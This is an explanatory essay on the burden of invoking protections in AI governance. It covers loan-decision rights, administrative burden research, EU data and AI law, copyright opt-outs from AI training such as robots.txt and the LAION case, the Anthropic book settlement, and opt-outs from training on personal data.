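# Who Carries the Burden of Invoking Protections in AI Governance

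## What it means for a protection to need invoking

Laws protect people from harmful uses of AI in two broad ways. Some rules bind a company or public body from the start, whether or not anyone complains. Others give the affected person a right but leave it to her to use it. She may object to the use of her data for training an AI system, ask why a program turned her down, or demand that a person review her case. The *burden of invoking* is the work she must do before such a right has any effect, from noticing that something happened to persisting after a first refusal. Legislatures can often pursue the same aim either way, and in those cases they choose who carries the burden.

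In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a loan. The bank's scoring program rates her a poor risk because a credit file confuses her with someone of the same name who once defaulted, and the bank refuses her within a minute. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system on people. The firm that built the program is the *developer*.

Suppose the law bans refusals based only on a program's score. A loan officer then has to review the application before the bank can refuse it, and has a fair chance of catching a mistaken score. The applicant doesn't have to do anything, or even know that the ban exists. If the bank ignores the ban, a supervisory authority has to find out and act, so the protection depends on enforcement. The bank must also pay a loan officer to review every application the program would have refused, including those it scored correctly, and those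 applicants wait longer for the same answer.

Suppose instead that the law puts a *standing duty* on the bank, an obligation that applies whether or not anyone asks. The bank may keep its program, but it must match every credit file against the applicant's date of birth before refusing anyone, and it must send each refused applicant a letter giving the reasons. The match exposes the confusion of names before any refusal goes out, so again she doesn't have to do anything. The letter, an *adverse decision notice*, matters when the check misses a mistake.

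If she has only a *right on request*, a protection that takes effect when the affected person asks for it, the refusal stands until she acts. She has to suspect that something went wrong, find out that a program scored her, learn that the law lets her object, work out whom to write to, and prove that she is not her namesake. If a form letter comes back, she has to write again or go to the authority or a court. If she gives up at any point, she is no better off than if she had no right.

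There are still good reasons to write rights that people must invoke. A person refused by a bank knows things about her own case that the bank does not. People differ in what they mind, and a right on request leaves the indifferent alone. Carefully reviewing every refusal takes far more work than reviewing the few that people dispute, and a right she holds herself does not depend on an authority's budget or priorities. But the argument depends on who asks. Scarce human attention goes where it does the most good if the people with the strongest cases come forward, but not if those who come forward are mainly people with time, schooling and confidence.

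Data rules involve the same choice when they set a default. Under an *opt-out* rule, a company may use a person's data until she objects, while under an *opt-in* rule it must wait until she agrees. Anyone who acts on her preference gets the same result under both rules. The rules differ only for people who do nothing, whose data the company may use under opt-out but not under opt-in.

An *explanation right* lets a person demand the reasons for a decision about her but doesn't change the decision. A *right to contest* lets her dispute the decision and have the organisation reconsider it, usually through *human review*, in which the reviewer is a person with the information and authority to change the result. She may well need the explanation first, since it is hard to rebut a reason she has never seen. Both rights commonly apply to *automated decisions*, which software makes or largely determines,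 though laws differ on what counts as one.

### From harm to remedy

A right that the applicant must invoke can get her the loan only if she notices the decision, learns that software played a part in it, knows she has a right, files a request, gets a proper answer from somebody who has looked at her case, and wins.

The first of these is trivial when she is refused a loan, but much harder when a program never shows her a job advertisement or sets a higher price for her than for her neighbour.

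In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the early part of this path into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience was injurious. Blaming is holding a person or organisation at fault and believing that something might be done. Claiming is taking the grievance to that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. The paper's running example is a shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years and takes his trouble breathing for granted. He names the injury when he comes to see his condition as a problem, blames when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks for compensation. A claim becomes a dispute once the other side rejects it, and a delay that the claimant takes for resistance also counts as a rejection.

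By their account, most potential claims are lost early, when people do not perceive the injury, do not see it as anybody's fault, or complain to friends but never to the party responsible. They add that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury and, if they do, less likely to voice a grievance. Automated refusals make self-blame easy. The applicant knows her finances are not perfect and has never seen the file that wrongly lists someone else's default, so she naturally concludes that the bank was right.

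A later line of research, on public administration, describes what the steps cost the person who takes them. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, developed the concept of *administrative burden* in a journal article, and Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, extended it to a book on American government. They distinguish three costs:

- *learning costs*, the effort of finding out what exists and how it works;
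- *compliance costs*, the effort of meeting rules and requirements, such as forms and documents;
- *psychological costs*, the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy that come with the encounter.

The loan applicant faces learning costs before she files a complaint, and compliance costs when she files it and while she persists in seeking a proper answer. Psychological costs can stop her at any stage. For instance, she may fear that complaining will hurt her standing with the bank she still wants to borrow from.

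The research began with citizens' dealings with the state, while banks, employers and platforms make many of the decisions at issue with AI. The same burdens arise in private dealings, and Martin, Delaney and Doyle give everyday examples such as switching insurers or returning goods. But a person wronged by a computer program may not know that there is anything to ask for, unlike someone applying for food assistance, who already knows she wants it. The older account of naming and blaming is therefore still needed alongside the newer one of burdens.

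Herd and Moynihan also insist that burdens are choices, and income tax is their clearest example. American taxpayers spend hours reporting figures that employers and banks have mostly sent to the government already. By one estimate, the tax authority could calculate the bill in advance for about 40 percent of taxpayers, who would only have to tick a box to agree. California has piloted such a scheme, ReadyReturn, since 2005, usually for fewer than 100,000 people. Its users rated it highly, but it did not spread. Intuit, which sells tax preparation software, spent heavily to oppose return-free filing, including $13 million on federal lobbying. The state already held most of the data and could have done the filing, but the work stayed with individuals partly because a company earned money from it.

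### How small gaps multiply

The six steps form a chain, and the share of harmed people who end up with a remedy follows from the ordinary rule for chained probabilities:

$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

$R$ is the share of harmed people who get a remedy, and each $p$ is the probability that a person completes a step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. For example, $p_4$ is the share who file among those who noticed the decision, learned about the software and knew about the right. The rule holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as nobody can skip one.

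In this invented example, everyone in two groups has been wrongly refused. Members of the well-placed group complete each of the first five steps with probability 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the hard-pressed group, whose members are short of time and help. The table shows the share of each group that remains after each step.

| Step completed | Well-placed (0.9 a step) | Hard-pressed (0.7 a step) | Ratio |
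|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the decision | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Learns that software played a part | 81% | 49% | 1.7 |
| Knows the right | 73% | 34% | 2.1 |
| Files | 66% | 24% | 2.7 |
| Gets a proper answer | 59% | 17% | 3.5 |

By the end, the well-placed are three and a half times as likely as the hard-pressed to have had a proper answer, although the groups do not differ dramatically at any single step. At the filing stage, for example, 90 percent of the well-placed and 70 percent of the hard-pressed go ahead, and an observer who studied only that stage might call the system tolerably fair. If both groups win half of the cases that get a proper answer, 30 percent of the well-placed and 8 percent of the hard-pressed get a remedy, and the ratio is still 3.5.

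The same numbers illustrate a warning about reforms to widen access to justice. Waived court fees, small claims courts and legal aid all work at the late stages. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that inequality takes effect earlier, so such reforms would mostly give further advantages to people who had already turned their experience into a dispute. Suppose a reform makes reviewers fairer and raises everyone's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. For every hundred wrongly refused people in each group, about 18 more of the well-placed and 5 more of the hard-pressed get a remedy. The ratio between the groups' remedy rates stays the same, but the gap grows from 21 to 34 percentage points.

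A reform could instead act at the start of the chain. If everyone received, read and understood a clear notice that stated the decision, named the software and set out the right, the first three steps would drop out. Then 81 percent of the well-placed and 49 percent of the hard-pressed would reach a proper answer, and the ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 1.7. Real notices do much less than this, but the arithmetic shows why it matters where in the chain a reform takes effect.

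The model can mislead in several ways. People sometimes skip steps. An ordinary complaint to the bank may succeed even if the applicant never learns that a program was involved, and the formula then understates how many people get a remedy. A disadvantage also probably does not stay the same at every step. The hard-pressed people who file are probably the most determined of their group, or had a helpful relative, and from then on they may do as well as anybody. If so, the true gap is narrower than the multiplication suggests. The same sorting makes the last step hard to interpret. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that the organisation changes in the person's favour, covers only people who appealed, and those who dropped out may have had better or worse cases. Researchers call this distortion a *selection effect*.

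The early steps are the hardest to measure. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, observed that even a good survey cannot record many of the injuries that nobody perceives. Felstiner and colleagues add that asking people about symptoms may itself alert them to an illness. They suggested ways around the problem. If a group's exposure to radiation implies that 30 percent will develop cancer and only 10 percent know they are sick, a researcher can test whether education helps people notice by comparing the schooling of those who know with that of everyone else. For unfair loan contracts, a researcher can read the contracts instead of asking the borrowers. The second approach should suit automated decisions well, since a bank's records can show whom the program refused and on what data. But an outsider needs the bank's consent or a legal power to see those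 records.

### What a low use rate can mean

The *use rate* is the share of people entitled to a protection who invoke it. It is often the only figure available, but a low rate can have at least five explanations, so it doesn't prove that the protection has failed. People may not know that the right exists. They may know about it but find it too much trouble or too expensive to invoke. They may be afraid of the bank, employer or benefits office they would be invoking it against. They may not care. Or they may be content with the decision, as most people are when a program approves them, and as many are when it refuses them for a reason they accept.

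The reasons people do not invoke a protection call for different remedies, and some need no remedy. A better notice helps people who do not know they have a right, but does little for those who are afraid to use it. A right may also work without anyone using it, for example if a bank checks its credit files more carefully because it expects complaints.

Herd and Moynihan give an example in which people don't apply for a mix of reasons. About half of the people eligible for American citizenship do not apply. Some simply do not want it, but surveys suggest that language, money and paperwork also weigh heavily in the decision. In their starkest case, the United States had 26,000 to 27,000 places a year for immigrants from Germany between 1932 and 1938, but did not fill them in any year before 1938. Jews were trying to leave Germany throughout this time, so the unfilled places did not reflect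 a lack of interest. Officials demanded police dossiers, military records, certified birth certificates and proof of money from people whose own government was hostile to them and was confiscating their property.

The best way to tell the explanations apart is to lower one cost and see whether use rises. In one experiment that Herd and Moynihan describe, researchers helped families complete the long form for American student aid, and college enrolment rose by 29 percent. Many of the families who had not been applying clearly wanted the aid. Another experiment sent low-income students a packet with suitable colleges, the real cost of each and vouchers for free applications. These students became 46 percent more likely to attend a selective institution than students who got no packet. This result also counts against indifference, but the experiment cut both learning costs and fees, so it cannot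 show which had held the students back.

Comparisons between programmes are weaker evidence. Nearly everyone eligible for Social Security, the American public pension, takes it up, compared with 42 to 52 percent of those eligible for the main cash benefit for poor families. Herd and Moynihan attribute much of this gap to the extra proof that programmes for the poor require. But the two programmes also differ in how much they pay and how much stigma they carry, and take-up figures alone do not separate these causes. Similarly, any single rate of use for a right against AI is hard to interpret without some evidence of how many people had something to complain about.

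### The European laws and where they stand

In the European Union, two laws set most of the rules at issue, and a package of amendments is changing both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It puts standing duties on organisations, which need a lawful ground for every use of such data, but much of the protection it gives individuals depends on their asking for it. For example, they can make an *access request* to see the data an organisation holds on them, and Article 22 lets them contest certain automated decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on rules that apply without a request. It bans some practices and puts standing duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring.

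The European Commission proposed the package, called the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025 to amend these and several other digital laws at once. The Commission promised businesses savings of up to 5 billion euros by 2029, while critics saw a loosening of privacy law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The package consists of two proposals, which have moved at very different speeds.

The part on AI is already law. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it has been in force since July. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems. Those for systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring were due on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products under EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. Until the credit-scoring duties start, a European in the loan applicant's position relies more on the GDPR, and therefore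 on rights she has to invoke herself.

Several provisions in the part on data, which is not law, would shift work onto individuals. Rijo explains that in the Commission's version, companies could develop and run AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. Organisations could refuse an access request judged abusive, or charge for it. They could also tell people less where their relationship with them is clear, which would make people less likely to notice that there is anything to object to.

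The Council, which represents the 27 governments, agreed its position on this part on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and added safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training. But they kept the general direction. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) judged that the Council would make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection.

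Negotiations between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, which it has struggled to do. Over the summer, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the draft from the two lead committees still had gaps because the political groups disagreed. In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps still far apart. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, which wants the simplifications to go further, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, the GDPR's rules on access, objection and automated decisions apply unamended.

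## How authors and artists opt out of AI training

Copyright gives writers, photographers and other creators a separate way to object to AI training, whether or not their work contains personal data. In the European Union, they do this by opting out. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for *text and data mining*, unless the *rightsholder*, who owns the copyright, has reserved the right to mine it. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. A reservation for an online work must be machine-readable.

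Once a photographer has made a valid reservation, a company needs a licence to mine her pictures. Lewis Silkin's *How to opt out your images from use in AI training* explains that her reservation does not affect scientific research, for which the directive has a separate exception with no opt-out.

The directive does not mention generative AI. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, addressed this on 3 November 2026 in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini model on the publisher's articles. But he added that Article 4 usually covers training, Cornelißen reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). The judges do not have to follow his opinion, though they often do. Other owners commonly face the same difficulty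 as the publisher, because they can rarely see what a developer has copied.

### What counts as machine-readable

This requirement was central to a German lawsuit that a professional photographer brought against LAION, a non-profit association. The photographer marketed his pictures through an agency, and CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* quotes the agency's website as forbidding visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access its content. In 2021, LAION downloaded one of his photographs from the site to check that the image matched its description. LAION was building a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which developers can use to train image generators.

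Hamburg's regional court dismissed the photographer's claim in September 2024 because it saw the dataset as scientific research. It suggested in passing that the agency's reservation, a sentence in ordinary prose, was machine-readable because language models can understand such text. Hamburg's court of appeal also ruled against him, on 10 December 2025, but rejected that suggestion. It accepted that the agency's reservation counted as the photographer's own, but found that it did not have the form the law requires (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, press release *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025).

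The judges held that a machine must be able to interpret a reservation, not just capture its text, so that an automated process leaves the work out. They applied this test to the technology of late 2021, before language models were widely available, and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would decide the same way about a download made in 2025. The appeal court also accepted the research exception, even though companies can use the dataset, so the photographer would have lost even with a valid reservation.

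Courts elsewhere disagree about what form a reservation must take. In 2024, an Amsterdam court held that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in a website's public data policy. Neither case concerned AI training. Szpunar took the middle position that robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, is a valid way to object, and that terms of use may also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. On that view, creators have less to do as crawlers improve, but they still have to guess what crawlers can interpret today.

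Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the photographer's further appeal in September 2026. Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges seemed ready to refer the case, including the question of machine-readable opt-outs, to the EU's Court of Justice. Their decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The AI Act adds duties that apply even when no one invokes this right. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy to identify and respect reservations, and must publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Its signatories, who include most of the largest American and European developers, commit to following websites' machine-readable preferences, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Szpunar said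 owners could use the published summaries to check whether developers respected their objections. But the summaries do not list individual works, so they will seldom show whether developers respected a particular author's objection.

### The tools for objecting

The most common tool is *robots.txt*, a text file in which a website's operator tells *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which parts of the site they may visit. Each crawler has its own name, and one company may run several. OpenAI, for instance, has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search results and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks to see. An operator who wants to refuse training but stay in search results has to know what each crawler does and keep track of new ones as companies launch them.

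Only someone who controls a website can edit its robots.txt, and the file has no effect on copies elsewhere. An illustrator who posts her work on a gallery platform depends on the platform's choice. If she has her own site and blocks every crawler there, a fan's repost on another site remains available to them. For these reasons, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution in a position paper for a workshop on internet standards.

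Publishers can embed an opt-out label in an e-book or PDF, and it stays with the work until someone converts the file or removes the label. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, recommended this to publishers in March 2026 as one of thirteen techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Others include tags on individual web pages, plain-language statements and firewalls. A novelist probably can't work through such a list the way a publisher with technical staff can.

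A registry would let owners list their works in one place for developers to check before training. It could help people without a website and cover copies wherever they appear, provided that developers consulted it and could recognise the works. Article 4 does not create one. Rights societies can also reserve rights on their members' behalf. One music rights society did so in the legal notice on its own website, according to a July 2026 judgment by a Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026). This spares its members the work, but a crawler that finds their lyrics on a fan site will not find the notice there.

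| Tool | Who can use it | Does it reach copies on other sites? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Whoever controls the website | No |
| Tag on a web page | Whoever controls the page | No |
| Label inside the file | Whoever produces the file | Yes, while the label survives |
| Registry | Any owner who can identify the work | Yes, if developers check it and recognise the copy |

None of these tools removes a work from a model already trained on it. Owners can use them only to tell developers what to leave out of future training. The Hamburg appeal court likewise looked at the reservation on the agency's site at the time of the download, so a reservation that an owner adds later does not apply to earlier copying.

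### A shared signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working for nearly two years on common signals for AI. Its working group has adopted two drafts. One defines the uses a site can refuse, and the other describes how to attach the refusal to content, using a line in robots.txt and a header, a short message that a server sends with each page. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reports that the group has nearly agreed on a definition of training but is still arguing about what happens after training, when a chatbot retrieves pages to answer a question.

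Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have moved ahead of the group by announcing support for a separate proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted on his own on 30 October 2026. It has no formal standing at the IETF. It lets a site refuse training by every participating developer with one entry in robots.txt, without listing their crawlers. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing support now, OpenAI plans to follow in the coming months and Google in 2027, while Meta has made no commitment.

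The signal makes opting out less work, but sites that have already opted out must repeat some of it. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing robots.txt rule counts as the new signal, not even a ban on all crawlers, so every site has to add it. Older blocks on OpenAI's crawlers will keep working, but Microsoft is withdrawing two tags that sites have used to refuse its AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that operators who rely on these tags will lose their opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch; Abu-Fadel gives the date as 1 February. Someone who opted out correctly years ago can therefore lose that protection if they don't hear about the change.

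Objecting may also reduce a site's audience. Google will treat the signal as a refusal of *grounding* too, meaning that Gemini will not retrieve the site's pages when it composes answers. A publisher therefore cannot use the signal to refuse training by Google and still get readers from Gemini.

Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition on publishing standards, objects that the proposal treats training as permitted until a publisher refuses. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive notes that the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. He still thinks the signal has some use, as one of "about 1,000 things you need to do".

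### How many sites object, and whether crawlers obey

The first surge of objections came in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 audit *Consent in Crisis* examined the websites behind widely used training datasets and found a rapid rise in restrictions, most often against OpenAI's crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews later research on popular sites, which found that growth in restrictions slowed after the first surge and that a small but rising number of sites invite AI crawlers.

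Most websites still have no robots.txt rule for AI crawlers. Specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* found such rules on 13 percent of the 668,523 sites it sampled in September 2026. In IPTC's sample, 41 percent of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 38.5 percent blocked the one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The two samples are made up of different kinds of sites, so the gap does not measure how much more often professional publishers object. The 13 percent also includes sites that welcome the crawlers, and some of the other 87 percent may have no rule because their owners want to appear in chatbots' answers.

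These numbers barely cover individual creators. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* observes that earlier studies concentrated on publishers, popular domains and the sources of training datasets. Counting websites also leaves out creators who don't have one, and counts a platform with a million artists as one decision. Some service companies now state preferences for their customers. Cloudflare, for instance, which delivers and protects websites, announced that it would add a line stating preferences on search and AI to the robots.txt files it manages, so a small site's file can contain preferences that its owner didn't write.

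*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by making the file stricter in stages. The first version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited them to a few pages, and the third banned most of them. On a scale where 1 is full compliance, crawlers for AI search scored 0.90, 0.67 and 0.35. They complied least with the ban, which is the instruction an objecting author would give. The researchers also recorded how the bots behaved with no restrictions, since a bot that rarely visits will seem to respect a waiting time by accident. These scores are for search crawlers, and crawlers that collect training data may behave differently.

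A crawler can read a site's robots.txt file once and apply it to many later visits, so a low share of requests for the file does not show that crawlers ignore it. Abu-Fadel reports that the firm ScalePost followed more than 50 publishers' sites for 30 days and counted about a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, of which 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That comes to about 1.5 million requests for the file, or an average of up to a thousand per site per day.

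### Britain's dispute over an opt-out

Developers prefer opt-outs to licences because they train on so many works. At one minute per image, clearing the rights to LAION's dataset would take 97.5 million hours, or more than 50,000 years of one person's work. Many owners are also impossible to find. A photograph on an abandoned blog may carry no name, and a rule that requires permission would keep it out of training even if the photographer would not have minded.

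Creators can answer that an opt-out puts the burden of searching on the side less able to do it. A company at least knows what it copies, while a photographer would have to find every site that carries her picture and every developer that might take it. Developers also wouldn't have to negotiate over each work separately, because a collective can license many at once. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes one such scheme, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. That scheme's existence doesn't prove that the same approach would work for training data from millions of individuals. Developers would also have to pay for collective licences, which many creators want them to do.

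The British government consulted on copyright and AI training until February 2025. LexBlog lists the four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow data mining without an opt-out, or allow it with an opt-out and more transparency. The government preferred the last, which would have moved British law close to Article 4. It received more than 11,500 responses, according to Osborne Clarke. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that only 3 percent backed the opt-out. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* reports that 88 percent wanted licences in all cases. Respondents were self-selected, and creators had strong reasons to write in, so these figures do not measure public opinion.

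According to Berry and Huang's summary of the responses, creators feared that developers would use their work without payment and then compete with them directly. On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The government has promised further work on creators' control over their material and on independent creatives. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that, until the law changes, copying protected works in Britain for commercial training requires a licence. British creators therefore do not have to object in advance, but if a company copies their work without a licence, they have to find out and sue.

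### The Anthropic book settlement

In the United States, authors won payment for past copying, but each eligible copyright owner had to claim it. Three writers sued Anthropic for downloading books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

Under the court's order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office, generally within five years of publication. Authors own copyright without registering, but American courts can generally award *statutory damages*, which don't require proof of loss, only for works registered early enough. Registration takes an application and a fee, and an author has to think of it years before any dispute.

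The condition excluded most of the books. The pirate collections held around seven million works, and 482,460 of them, about 7 percent, made the final list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that foreign and unregistered works made up the vast majority. Some of the seven million may have been duplicates or out of copyright, so the share of wronged owners who qualified could be higher.

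The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reports that owners claimed 440,490 of the books on the list, or 91.3 percent, compared with around 10 percent in a typical class action. On 19 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, the figure was about 54 percent.

Several features of the Anthropic settlement encouraged claims. The expected payment was about $3,000 a book, and the whole fund after costs goes to those who claim, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains. The authors' lawyers designed the notices and forms for a high claims rate, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). A published list of eligible works showed owners that Anthropic had copied their books, so they did not have to prove it. Few opt-outs from AI training offer any of these advantages.

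However, the 91.3 percent is a share of books rather than people. The 99,450 claims filed by 19 March covered 264,809 works, an average of 2.7 each, and a publisher with many titles can raise the rate far more than a writer with one novel. The figure therefore cannot show whether authors without an agent or an active publisher claimed as often as other authors.

With money on offer and a public list, owners of nine in ten eligible books came forward within months. This bears on the developers' argument that owners are too hard to find. But these were registered books, whose owners had already put their names on a public record, and much of what developers collect from the web has no such record.

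## How people opt out of the use of their personal data

Few people own a copyright worth defending against an AI developer, but almost everyone has left posts, photographs or messages with a company that trains AI. Copyright reservations cover only works. For personal data, Article 21 of the GDPR provides a *right to object*, and whether people need it depends on which of the GDPR's six lawful grounds the company chooses for using the data. A company that relies on consent must ask first and wait for people to agree. A company that relies on *legitimate interest* may start training without asking, so people who do not want their data used have to opt out. To rely on this ground, the company must have a lawful aim and need the data to pursue it, and people's interests must not outweigh its own.

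A person who objects to the use of her data has to give a reason based on her own situation, and the company may carry on if it can show compelling reasons that override hers. It must stop without argument only if it is using the data for direct marketing. Still, an objection forces the company to justify itself, and the company has to tell her about the right to object by the time it first contacts her.

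### Meta and its European users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied on legitimate interest. In June 2024 it told European users that it would soon train its AI on their public posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, raised concerns, as did the consumer organisation for North Rhine-Westphalia, and Meta postponed the plan. The Irish regulator then asked the board of European data protection authorities for general criteria, which the board issued in December. Meta later presented a revised plan with a start date of 27 May 2025.

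Much of the bargaining was about how users would object. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) reports that Meta notified all users in both years, gave them longer to react, and simplified the objection form, which now had to work inside the apps and in every European country. These changes removed most of the early steps between harm and remedy for users who read the notification. The regulator let the training go ahead and required a report on the safeguards by October 2025.

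Objecting to Meta's use of personal data for AI training took little effort. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), a user opened a form and received a confirmation, after which the objection took effect. Users could leave the field for reasons blank, although Article 21 would have let Meta require reasons. One objection covered all of a user's linked accounts, but users had to repeat it for each separate account. heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* gave 26 May as the last day to keep old posts out of the training altogether. Users can object at any time, but a later objection covers only later training.

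The consumer organisation asked Cologne's higher regional court for an injunction to stop the training for everybody, including people who would never open the form. It argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary and proportionate, that the posts would include sensitive data, and that Meta's safeguards would do little in practice. Meta answered that it had no equally suitable but less intrusive way to teach its AI about regional customs.

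The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025. In the judgment, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the judges accepted legitimate interest as the legal ground. They also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from two services without consent. In their view, "combining" means linking one person's data across services, and Meta was only putting partly de-identified fragments from both into a single training set. They acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree. The court reviewed the case quickly in urgent proceedings and could not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, so its decision settles less than a full judgment would.

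Hamburg's data protection authority disagreed and opened urgent proceedings shortly before the start date to keep the data of people in Germany out of Meta's training for at least three more months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). But Meta began on schedule, and on the same day the authority was explaining to users how to object.

### What an objection to Meta cannot reach

Even a prompt objection covers only what a person has posted from her own accounts. If her brother has a public album with pictures of her, her objection does not cover them. The Hamburg authority advises asking the other user to object or to delete the pictures, so the burden on her includes finding the pictures and persuading a relative, an employer, or a former friend to act.

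People who never joined a Meta service have a harder time opting out. Meta has also trained on data from the open internet and data it licensed from other companies. It offers a separate form for objecting to this, but that form requires more detail than the one for Meta's users, as well as supporting documents.

People also cannot withdraw their data from a model that has already been trained on it, which the Hamburg authority considers irreversible with present technology. Meta says it also trains on conversations with its chatbot and offers no way to object. The Cologne case did not deal with those conversations because the consumer organisation had limited its application to what users publish. Users can also keep their posts out of training by making them private, but strangers can then no longer read them, which is a real drawback for a small business or a local campaigner.

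### Chatbots and other networks

Other large services made similar choices. The table gives the terms for personal accounts as the companies set them in 2025.

| Service | Default | Where to refuse | Earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On | Data controls, under "Improve the model for everyone" | Refusal covers new conversations |
| Claude (Anthropic) | User must choose, with the switch preset to on | Privacy settings | Refusal covers future training only |
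| Gemini (Google) | On for adults | Activity setting | Google may keep chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |
| LinkedIn | On, in the EU from November 2025 | Data privacy settings | Refusal does not undo past training |
| Facebook and Instagram posts | On | Objection form | Refusal does not undo past training |

A company can change its terms for using personal data without any action by the user. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not ordinarily train its models on consumers' chats. It then announced that it would do so unless users opted out, and that it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days. Users who had chosen Claude for its earlier policy had to notice the announcement and opt out.

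OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data unless those customers agree to share it. A student using the same model at home therefore has to opt out, while a company with a legal department does not. The reason is commercial, since businesses would otherwise switch providers, but it also shows that the companies can run an opt-in system when customers insist on one.

When these companies introduced their terms, none of them published the share of users who refused, and neither the Irish nor the Hamburg regulator reported how many objections Meta received. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate an opt-out rate.

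### What defaults do to choices

Some experiments have changed only the default. For *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had just completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. The contact list included 48 percent of people when they had to tick a box to join it, and 96 percent when they had to tick a box to stay off it.

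Ticking a box takes a second, so effort cannot explain much of the difference. Some people probably had no firm preference, and others may have read the default as a recommendation. When the switch that controls training on personal data is several menus deep, the effort of finding it gives people another reason to keep the default.

An experiment of this kind doesn't show which default better matches what people want. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) came closer to showing this by adding a group with no default. The researchers asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When non-donation was the default, 42 percent chose to donate, compared with 82 percent when donation was the default and 79 percent when people had to choose without a default. For organ donation, then, the opt-out default (donation)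 matched most people's choice.

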